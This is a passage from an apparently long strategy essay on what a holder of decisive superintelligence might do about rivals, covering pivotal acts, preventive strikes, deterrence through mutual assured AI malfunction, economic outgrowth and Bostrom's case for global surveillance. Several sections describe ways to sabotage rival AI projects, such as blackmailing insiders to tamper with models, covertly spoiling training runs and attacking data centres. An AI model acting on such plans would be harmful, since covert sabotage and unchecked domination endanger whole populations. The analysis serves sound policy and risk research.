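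Tyre was unsure how to interpret these cases. He suggested that aggressors have usually wanted to take things from their victims, not annihilate them, and that very lopsided wars end so quickly, or start so seldom, that people don't think of them as examples. A well-meaning holder doesn't want to annihilate anyone either. If a method of attack works only for people who will accept enormous destruction, the holder has reason to fear its worst rivals but wouldn't be willing to use the method itself.

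Several of Herd's commenters denied that attack has so large an advantage. One argued that whoever set an AI loose would have far fewer resources than all the people defending against it, and that both sides could use AI to grow exponentially. Herd answered that the defenders would start late, because decent people would be reluctant to turn the world over to military production. He also thought it much easier to release a lot of energy than to build something that can withstand it, but he ended by saying that the reality is unknown. Another commenter, who said the answer would change what they did, had found only an old forum post and an online poll with 30 votes on the question. There are academic models of it, including those by Trager and by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, but nobody can yet check their assumptions.

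To explain what it would mean for intelligence to decide conflicts, Tyre imagines two AIs commanding fleets of drones, one AI 50% smarter than the other, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent AI would need to make up the difference. Resources decide the fight if a few would do, but if it would need thousands, intelligence decides it and even a slightly smarter opponent is deadly. Tyre finds this second case alarming because he is thinking of a hostile AI smarter than anything on the defenders' side. The holder, by contrast, has the smartest AI, so it would be very safe if intelligence decided conflicts, but only until a rival's AI became even slightly smarter.

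The condition about cost matters because governments can ban things that are expensive and obvious. Nuclear weapons strongly favour attack, but making them requires scarce uranium and a complicated process, and only about nine states have them. Tyre thinks that if making a nuclear explosion were as easy as passing a current through a piece of metal, there would be very little hope of stopping nuclear weapons from spreading.

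Governments might still be able to control a cheap weapon if only an expensive AI could design it, because they could control the AI. A commenter on Herd's post thought governments could pause AI for decades by controlling little besides the most advanced chip manufacturing, which depends on tools that only a few countries make. Herd replied that better algorithms would soon let people build dangerous AI with the chips they already had. The commenter thought algorithms had improved only modestly, becoming perhaps ten times more efficient since 2017. The case for a pivotal act depends more on this disagreement than on any other. As long as dangerous AI needs huge data centres, the holder has a few visible rivals and can bargain with them. If small groups could build it on ordinary computers, the holder would have to worry about far more people, most of whom it could not identify.

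Tyre expects both conditions to hold eventually even if they fail at first, because each new generation of AI would open up new technologies and give the conditions another chance to hold. His examples also show that the advantage can shift back. Cannons dominated naval warfare until ironclads appeared, and submarines dominated merchant ships until the convoy system defeated them. A holder might therefore only need to survive until someone found a countermeasure, but if losing were irreversible, it might lose for good before then. Tyre's argument also implies that a pivotal act has no natural end, since a new technology could bring the danger back at any time.

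### The cost of planning it

If Tyre's conditions hold, someone has to prevent dangerous projects, but he leaves open whether that would be a single group, a state or a coalition. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues that an AI company should not plan to do it alone. He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that one project probably will if the world lets them all run. He denies that the first company to succeed must therefore shut down the others by force. It could instead demonstrate its systems to influential outsiders who had not believed such capabilities possible, and they could help regulate AI.

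Critch worries mainly about the years before any strike. A company with such a plan has to hire people who are comfortable being at odds with the rest of the world, and these people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the company grows and people leave for competitors, the staff will begin to distrust each other. If they get a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can shut them down or defend itself. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive would have to wonder whether employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good might turn on their own.

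A plan to end the race by disabling rival projects could make the race more dangerous. Rivals would hear of the plan from people who had left the project. They would fear for their own safety, race harder and take more risks. They might not wait for proof of the plan before acting. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states and companies could strike merely because they thought a rival was making progress.

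This prediction is plausible, but Critch gives no cases of organisations that tried. It also applies best to a company that has the plan for years. In Herd's revised scenario, leaders form the plan only after seeing what their AI can do, so they would avoid most of these problems but still face pressure to act rashly.

A commenter on Herd's post thought companies would not disable rival projects, because breaking into other people's systems is illegal, the leading AI companies generally obey the law, and none had given any sign of planning a pivotal act. This is some evidence of what the companies intended at the time, but weaker evidence of what they would do in a situation none of them had faced. The same commenter thought the American government or military was more likely to act.

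Others thought Critch was too hopeful about institutions. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what good it does to call this the United Nations' job if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a defender of pivotal acts saw no smooth path from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate action. But one critic who later reviewed Critch's post conceded that governments had moved "marginally closer" to stopping AI work over the previous year, though a ban still looked unlikely.

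Critch's alternative to a pivotal act is a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out part of a large change. His example is a worldwide network that makes computers much more secure and shuts down any that seem to be running a rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was unimpressed and asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. His own usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the chips that run advanced AI. He said he had chosen a frightening example on purpose, to be frank about how frightening all such plans are.

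Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work among many parties does not make it gentle, though it could affect whether anyone dominates. If a dozen governments each ran part of the network and could switch that part off, they could check each other. But people in countries outside the arrangement would be no freer than under a single holder.

### From export limits to force

A holder that wanted to slow or stop its rivals would have milder options than a pivotal act. By Pettit's definition of domination, an option avoids it only if the people affected keep some power to resist or end what is being done to them.

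| Option | What the holder does | Does it stop short of domination? |
|---|---|---|
| Export limits | Refuses to sell rivals its chips or AI | Yes, if they can still buy or build their own |
| Negotiated halt | Agrees with rivals that everyone will stop | Yes, if the others can hold the holder to it |
| Threats | Tells rivals to stop or suffer for it | No, because they obey a power they cannot check |
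| Sabotage | Damages their projects without consent | No, because the owners have no say and no appeal |
| Open force | Destroys or seizes their projects | No, unless someone can call the holder to account |
| Outgrowing | Expands until other economies hardly matter | No, if it succeeds completely |

Export limits would do little to calm a frightened holder, because rivals could carry on with their projects. A negotiated halt could do more, but much depends on whether the holder stops too. Herd's moratorium exempts its enforcers. One of his commenters proposed a more even-handed version, in which AI chips would work only with regular approval from the treaty's members as a whole, so that nobody could seize them for private use. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* suggests a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight that all parties could verify. Herd doubts that states would keep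 such a treaty even after signing it. Any version that bound the holder would also require it to give up the advantage that protects it if others cheat.

Sabotage may be harder to restrain than open force, though it seems milder, because its victims may not know that anyone has attacked them. When a government sends soldiers, people can see who is responsible and organise against it.

A holder could in principle use force once without dominating, if it disabled one project that was about to cause a catastrophe and then answered to a court that could punish it for acting wrongly. But as with Harms's courts, the holder would first have to give the court real power over its AI, and it would be reluctant to do that if it feared how the court might use that power.

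### Outgrowing everyone else

A holder might hope to outgrow its rivals instead of disabling them. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a tentative essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive advantage without using aggression or breaking any international norm.

Ordinary growth would not be enough, because two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AI could change this by letting a country turn its output into more workers, in the form of software and robots, who produce more output in turn. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. (He notes that most economists do not expect so large an acceleration.) In his simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches this size at time t, where k sets the overall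 speed:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

If two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, the formula gives the larger one infinite output at some time T. No real economy would get that far, but the gap widens long before T. The larger economy has 67 per cent of world output at 0.5T, 86 per cent at 0.9T and 98 per cent at 0.99T.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow roughly as one economy. A country can therefore outgrow all the others only if it starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together have more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent.

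Davidson's main doubt is that countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, as China did with DeepSeek-R1, an AI model built by copying and improving on American training methods. To prevent this, the leader would have to guard its technology closely and forbid its own companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort that conflicts with American values. He thinks it would most likely happen if a group of allies extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. It might also follow a coup by a small group that wanted power.

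The allies would have reason to be wary of each other. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a common ideology or binding commitments could hold such a bloc together.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a contributor to the AI 2027 scenario argued that the rest of the world would copy the leader's technology far too slowly to matter. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years at the normal pace, and people elsewhere would still be taking the leader's products apart at human speed. Davidson replied that those people would have AI to help them, and could catch up if AI stopped improving quickly while factories still took years to build. The commenter agreed that this could happen if industry expanded slowly, but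 he expected it to expand fast. He also conceded that the leader would at some point have to use its economic lead to gain control of territory or of resources in space, because otherwise the rest of the world would eventually catch up.

That concession undermines the idea that growth is a gentler route. A country with 99 per cent of world output would dominate everyone else in Pettit's sense even if it had never used force or sabotaged a laboratory. Its size would also do little to protect it from a small group with a cheap and deadly weapon, so a holder that feared such a group would still want to stop the group by other means.

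## How would rivals react, and would that make the holder more aggressive?

A holder that tries to stop other projects, by whatever means, gives their owners a reason to protect themselves. What they do will depend on how dangerous they think the holder is, and they know much less about its intentions than it does.

### Why goodwill would not reassure rivals

The holder knows that it means well, but its rivals can judge it only by what it builds and says. A holder that planned to conquer them would offer the same reassurances. Rivals also can't infer the holder's intentions from the AI's obedience, because a corrigible AI would carry out kind and cruel instructions alike.

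Some of what rivals hear may alarm them. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials in Moscow or Beijing would have little reason to find this hopeful.

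A rival could also trust the present holder completely and still not want to live under its successors. Leaders retire and die, and governments lose elections. Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, which would make a successful coup far more likely. If each change of leadership has a 5 per cent chance of putting a dangerous person in control, the chance that at least one of ten changes does so is about 40 per cent.

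Even a holder whose goodwill was permanent could lose control of its AI by accident. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a state threatens other states' survival whether it keeps or loses control of a very powerful AI. If the argument from fear is right, a well-meaning holder also has reasons to disable its rivals' projects, so a rival that believed everything the holder said about its motives could still expect sabotage.

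### Reciprocal fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how mutual fear can then lead to violence that neither side wants. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may worry that the other is about to shoot, and each knows the other has the same worry, so one may fire out of fear alone. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

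Suppose that lasting restraint on both sides is worth 10 to each party, striking first is worth 8, and being struck first is worth 0. Each party, like the peaceful holder in Herd's scenario, then does better to strike if it thinks the chance of being struck is above 20 per cent.

Here the rival is making the calculation too. Neither side wants to strike if it trusts the other, since holding back is then worth 10 and striking only 8. Some outside doubt has to start the process, but even a small doubt can then grow.

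For example, suppose ordinary leaders will strike if they think the risk of being attacked is above 20 per cent. Both sides know that there is a 10 per cent chance that the other's leaders are aggressors who will strike whatever happens, and a 15 per cent chance that they are unusually nervous and will strike if they think the risk is above 8 per cent. The risk from aggressors alone is enough to make nervous leaders strike. This brings the total risk to 25 per cent, so ordinary leaders strike as well. If the chance of aggressors had been 7 per cent, only aggressors would have struck. A rumour that raised the estimate from 7 to 10 per cent could therefore turn a 7 per cent chance of attack into a certainty.

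A party becomes much calmer if it can absorb an attack. With the other values unchanged, the threshold rises like this:

| Value left after suffering the first strike | The party strikes if it puts the chance of an attack above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 9 | Never |

In the last row, the worst result of waiting (9) is better than the result of striking (8), so the party has no preemptive motive to strike, however likely an imminent attack is. A holder that secure still has a preventive motive, because a rival that can take only 1 unit from it today may be able to take everything in ten years.

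Rivals no longer have to worry that the holder will panic. But they can also no longer hurt it, and the risk of being hurt might have made it hesitate before launching a preventive attack on them.

The value of 9 is also hard to reach. A holder doesn't reach it if its cities are within range of a rival's nuclear missiles, or if it has no defence against an engineered disease. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) discusses whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before very capable AI arrives or in the race itself. Schelling's reasoning suggests that a leader is most dangerous when it is far enough ahead to frighten others but still vulnerable to them.

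### Would states attack an AI project?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would act before anyone gained a decisive advantage. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect other states to disable its project, and knowing this may deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this position, without any treaty.

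Hendrycks and colleagues expect attacks to escalate in steps, starting with espionage. A state could then blackmail insiders into tampering with the AI, or have hackers quietly spoil the training so that the finished system performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems and power plants that data centres depend on, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

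They also doubt that a project could protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

This kind of deterrence has to be maintained, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other which acts would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

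The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does not find the threat credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit all of the hundreds of sites in the other country that matter to its AI industry without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, especially since there is no obvious point at which to attack.

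Mazarr's first objection applies more strongly to missile strikes than to cyberattacks, because hackers may only need to reach the one system that a rival is training. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but that was part of a wider conflict, and neither country has nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is harder to use as a deterrent, because a threat deters people only if they know about it, and the cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend work partly because the victim may mistake them for ordinary faults. Mazarr's point about the missing threshold applies at every step. A state that attacks too early damages a harmless project, but if it waits for proof, the holder may already be beyond its reach.

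RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. But they thought a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

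By that comparison, the holder is more likely to attack than its rivals are. This may be because a state with a monopoly on AGI would know what the technology could do and could use it in the attack, while a state without AGI would have to start a war over something it had never seen work.

A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes the four things that the RAND researchers think leaders would weigh:

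- how large and how fast the shift in power would be
- whether an attack would prevent it
- what the attack would cost
- whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway

Rivals are most likely to attack if their leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first country to get it will keep its lead. If AI instead spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Even leaders who believed the worst would have to think they could attack without starting a general war, which might destroy them anyway.

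Clark noted that advisers who explain to government officials how powerful AI may become may make those officials readier to attack. But if the advisers keep quiet, they are left hoping that things turn out well while the people in charge do not understand what is happening. A holder would face a similar problem, because showing rivals how strong its AI is might persuade them to give up or that they have to act immediately.

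Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence could also give rivals a reason to attack. People who want the United States to hurry assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see a successful American project as a threat to their existence. They might risk a limited attack to stop it, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

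Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid that danger, and think that each fails:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- It might hide how far it had got. A project this large would probably give itself away through its energy use, its supply chains and the activity of its researchers.
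- Its rivals might expect to win and see no need to attack. That would require a very close race, which would leave the United States without the lead that was supposed to give it time to be careful.

Security that stops rivals from keeping up by stealing the research may lead them to use force instead. Very tight security would also tend to concentrate a project in one place, where a single attack could destroy it.

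Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and will race only if it expects the others to. Schelling's numbers have the same structure, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma that Herd described.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is persuasive about the years before anyone has a superintelligence, but it applies less directly to a holder that is already past them. They think rivals would see a slow rise to dominance coming and interfere, so a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap. The holder would then have had little time to earn anyone's trust.

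They also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that were behind regularly started fighting. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, since players do not risk their own cities.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting leaders to start a war over superintelligence. They doubt it would happen, because superintelligence is still theoretical and officials are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. The two leading countries are the United States and China, so bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country doing so over activity that looks harmless.

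However, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. A crisis might also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, because an AI race would make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous. Since nobody can measure AI power reliably, both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

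These writers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues count stealing models and spoiling training as part of deterrence, whereas Burdette and Demelash estimated the chance of war, and there could be a lot of sabotage without a war. Nearly everyone in the dispute also accepts that an attack becomes more likely as leaders become convinced that AI will bring decisive power. The doubts Rendall and colleagues list are mostly about the present, and a working superintelligence would remove the first of them.

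### How rivals' defences could frighten the holder

Rivals that fear an attack can hide their projects, spread them over many sites or build stronger defences. They may do this purely to protect themselves. But the holder then knows less about what they are doing and has to decide how to interpret the missing information.

Suppose the holder needs a year to disable a rival's project and believes the rival will catch up in four to six years. The holder can wait three years before acting and still be completely safe. Now suppose the rival conceals its work, and the holder can only estimate that the rival will catch up in one to nine years. The middle of the range is still five years, but a holder that wants to be completely safe now has to start at once, even though it has learned nothing bad about the rival.

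A holder that weighs likely harms and benefits, instead of planning for the worst case, will not always react this way. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance that a rival will do 100 units of harm. An attack would itself do 10 units of harm and have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the rival. It would therefore prevent only 8 units on average, so the holder leaves the rival alone. If the rival hides its work and the holder's estimate of the danger doubles to 20 per cent, the same attack would prevent 16 units and becomes worthwhile. But if the rival's precautions also halve the attack's chance of success, it would again prevent only 8 units, and the holder leaves the rival alone.

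Hiding a project can provoke an attack if the holder still thinks it could destroy the project. Defences that work frighten the holder more but give it less reason to strike. The holder can still do harm, because it may look for other ways to control the people who run a project it cannot destroy.

A rival would also find it hard to take every precaution at once. Secrecy is easiest in one closed facility with a small staff, the kind of target Katzke and Futerman warn about. Spreading the work across many sites protects it from a single attack but gives spies more buildings to watch and more employees to recruit. This tradeoff limits how much the rival can hide from the holder.

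Specialists disagree about whether defending data centres would ease tensions at all. The RAND researchers whom Clark quotes want countries to build dispersed, well-protected data centres with spare capacity, because an attack that cannot succeed is not worth making. Hendrycks and colleagues want the superpowers to agree not to fortify theirs. They warn that even rumours of fortification could make a rival think someone was about to try for dominance. They compare such an agreement to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

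Both sides have a point, because protection changes two motives. In Schelling's calculation, it raises the value of what a party keeps after an attack, which makes that party less likely to strike in a panic. But if rivals rely on being able to sabotage the leader, protecting the leader removes that ability and gives them more reason to attack before the protection is finished. Better defences for the weaker side do not have this drawback unless the stronger side thinks it needs to be able to destroy the weaker side, as a holder that fears worse actors may well think.

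Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training an AI are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide. This unpredictability also means that once people expect sabotage, they may blame an enemy for an ordinary failure. The holder could retaliate for an attack that never happened, and the rival, knowing it did nothing, would take the retaliation as proof that the holder had been looking for an excuse.

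### Where the spiral would stop

Rivals can make each other more afraid without their fear growing forever. Suppose each side's estimate of the danger rises by half as much as the other's just rose. If one side's estimate first rises by 10 points, further rises of 5, 2.5 and so on follow, for a total of 20 points across both sides, including the first 10. If each rise were as large as the one before, the estimates would keep rising until something else stopped them.

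Resilience could stop this escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. In Schelling's terms, this would bring the country closer to the point where it never strikes out of fear. If every party could reach that point, rumours would be much less likely to provoke an attack. But resilience does less to remove the motive for preventive attack, since a holder that can survive anything its rivals have today may still worry about what they will have later.

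Deterrence could also stop the spiral, as MAIM is meant to, but it has to work before one side has a decisive advantage, because afterwards the others can no longer disable that side's project. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last indefinitely, and hope that states will use the time to agree on ways of checking each other's work. Such checks might reassure rivals if only an honest holder could pass them.

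Without resilience or deterrence, the spiral ends when the weaker side can no longer respond. The weaker side may give up its projects, or the holder may destroy them. The holder would then be safe from those rivals and would dominate them. Small countries and private laboratories are the most likely to end up this way because they cannot retaliate. Their efforts to hide would give the holder new reasons to act against them but would not make acting much more dangerous.

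### How Washington and Beijing read each other

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin and comes mostly from public statements, which may differ from what officials say in private. American officials often describe AI development as a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so. His administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

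American policy has been less consistent than the rhetoric. The government repeatedly loosened its limits on exports of advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200s to China under certain conditions. Letting a rival buy the hardware would be strange if officials firmly believed that the first to reach superintelligence would dominate the world.

Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is racing toward superintelligence. Neither American nor Chinese work shows the level of secrecy and control that surrounded nuclear weapons development. The paper cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying for policies meant to beat China comes from technology companies, which benefit from those policies and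 know more about AI than officials do. A holder could likewise be misled about how dangerous its rivals were if it relied on people who profited from the contest.

This suggests that American fears of a Chinese rival could help create one, because China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. A secret Chinese programme is still possible, though one large enough to compete would be hard to hide completely.

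Less is publicly known about how Chinese officials see American AI. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists value a nuclear balance in which each side remains vulnerable to the other, even if their forces are unequal. An AI that protected the United States from retaliation would end that balance. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, China will watch American projects closely, and American security probably isn't good enough to keep it from following their technical progress. But influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence.

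That doubt may be keeping the situation calm, since a government has little reason to sabotage a project it expects to fail. If the doubters are wrong, China might change its mind only when an American system was already close to giving its owner a decisive advantage, and China would then have very little time to find out what the owner intended.

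## Why would stopping rivals lead to wider surveillance?

Disabling rival projects only delays them. The people who worked on them still have their knowledge, anyone can read their published research, and any chips the holder missed still work. The holder therefore has to keep looking for new projects, which are likely to be better hidden.

Something like this happened in Iraq after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq secretly enriched uranium to build a bomb, and other countries learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. United Nations inspectors then destroyed much of the equipment. They installed cameras and sensors at Iraqi sites because Iraqi scientists still knew how to do the work.

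### Harms's sketch

Max Harms has described how such monitoring might work under a benevolent principal. The principal asks the superintelligence to list every catastrophic risk, including other AIs, nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids, and to find the least invasive way of dealing with each. For rival AIs, Harms imagines airborne nanomachines that find every computer on Earth and attach hardware to track its activity. If someone starts to build a powerful new AI, the hardware melts the computer. To protect privacy, a temporary copy of the superintelligence would review the data, decide whether to melt the machine, and then erase itself.

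Harms stresses that he has not thought deeply about this and offers it only as a sketch. He also lists less intrusive options. The principal could ask the AI for a guide to building another AI with good values of its own, and then follow it. Or the AI could help world leaders talk until they agreed on ordinary laws. In a later comment, though, he said he had deliberately put surveillance and a ban ahead of the guide, because people are still so confused about ethics that they need a plan they can trust despite that confusion.

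For readers who doubt that nanomachines are possible, Harms suggests that ordinary robots could instead track computer parts, mostly at the factories that make them, and defeat military resistance when necessary. This approach may require more force than using nanomachines.

### How the watched population grows

Harms's machines watch every computer, but a holder could begin by watching far fewer. In 2026, training the most capable AI takes enormous data centres that only a few organisations own. The holder would have to watch more computers as researchers find algorithms that get the same result with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls threefold each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 410 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵).

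The true rate is uncertain. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Its researchers got somewhat higher rates with a different method in late 2025. The commenter on Herd's post who thought algorithms had become only ten times more efficient since 2017 was assuming a much slower rate. Over five years, these differences become very large:

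| Assumed rate of progress | Chips needed after five years |
|---|---|
| Tenfold in seven years | About 19,000 |
| Halving every 14 months | About 5,100 |
| Threefold a year | About 410 |
| Halving every 5 months | About 24 |

A holder could still watch everyone who owned 19,000 advanced chips. Far more people could get hold of 24. Suppose 10 organisations own at least 100,000 chips, and the number of owners rises in proportion as the threshold falls. Then about 2,400 organisations own at least 410, and the holder has to watch 240 times as many as it did at the start. (This leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, which would make the number grow faster.)

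The number might not grow so quickly, for two reasons. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many efficiency gains appear mainly in very large training runs, and that small models have improved much more slowly. A group with 410 chips might therefore get less help from new algorithms than the average suggests. The holder's defences would also improve, so an AI that could defeat them today might be harmless to the holder in five years. But some capabilities, such as designing a lethal disease, could stay dangerous despite better defences.

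If a few dozen chips were enough for that, counting chips would no longer work. The holder would have to look inside ordinary computers or watch the people who use them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for surveillance on that scale. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). But the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and no one can put a drawn ball back.

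Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at controlling what people and states do. By devastation he means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He describes four ways it could happen:

- **Destruction becomes easy.** If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few people would use one.
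- **Attacking becomes attractive.** A new weapon might let whichever state struck first destroy the other and survive.
- **Small harms add up.** Millions of people might each gain a little from something that together ruined the climate.
- **An experiment goes wrong.** Scientists might destroy the world by accident, after taking reasonable care.

A race to superintelligence could belong with the attractive attacks. Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. An AI that small groups could build cheaply would be closer to the easy bomb, the case that leads most directly to watching everyone.

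Bostrom makes the case for surveillance largely by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Keeping an idea secret only delays its spread, because someone else will rediscover it. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die.

Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. Nobody knows how many would-be destroyers it would take to cause a disaster, and halving their number prevents one only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. If the uncertainty spans six powers of ten, halving covers about 5 per cent of that range. If it spans three, halving covers about 10 per cent. Bostrom gives 5 to 10 per cent as a plausible reduction in the risk. Similarly, a holder of superintelligence that shut down half of all dangerous projects might be hardly any safer if one of the remaining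 projects could defeat it.

Society would therefore need what Bostrom calls extremely effective preventive policing. In one of his illustrations, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that, at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

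Earlier police states could not have afforded worldwide surveillance, because people had to do the watching. The East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people. At that ratio, watching 8 billion people would take roughly 45 million staff, not counting informers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI can support authoritarian rule, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour needed for large-scale surveillance. A superintelligence would presumably lower both much further, so cost would be little restraint on whoever controlled it.

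Surveillance would also have to cover every country. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom therefore argues that the world would need global governance strong enough to make every state take part. He says a superpower dominant enough to impose surveillance on everyone else could in theory provide this. Someone whose superintelligence gave them a decisive advantage would fit that description.

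A holder also could not safely wait for the danger to appear. Bostrom thinks there might be only hours or days between a dangerous discovery and its first use, while a system like the freedom tag would take years to build. One option is to build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system fully on.

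He concedes other risks. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to force its views on everyone. People who knew they were being recorded might become more guarded and conventional. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, political progress might end permanently, because nobody would be free to try an alternative.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure his hypothesis is false. He does not say whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh the costs, and he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials in biology laboratories. But he also points out that a well-intentioned system begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened people would build in a crisis. This argument applies the fear of worse actors to surveillance itself, and it would give any government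 that believed its own intentions were good a reason to build the system first.

The system's mistakes would mostly harm innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would be hard to reach. Suppose one person in a million is a would-be destroyer, which makes 8,000 in a world of 8 billion. A system that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag 8 million of them, or a thousand for every plotter.

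### Bostrom's critics

In a 2018 post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive. People in the technology industry often said they were, but he had never seen anyone show it with data. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors could do and found none. Hanson also worried that very unlikely disasters make a poor basis for policy, because extreme scenarios that favour stronger government are hard to weigh against equally extreme ones that favour weaker government. He thought Bostrom had looked harder for new benefits of governance than for new drawbacks.

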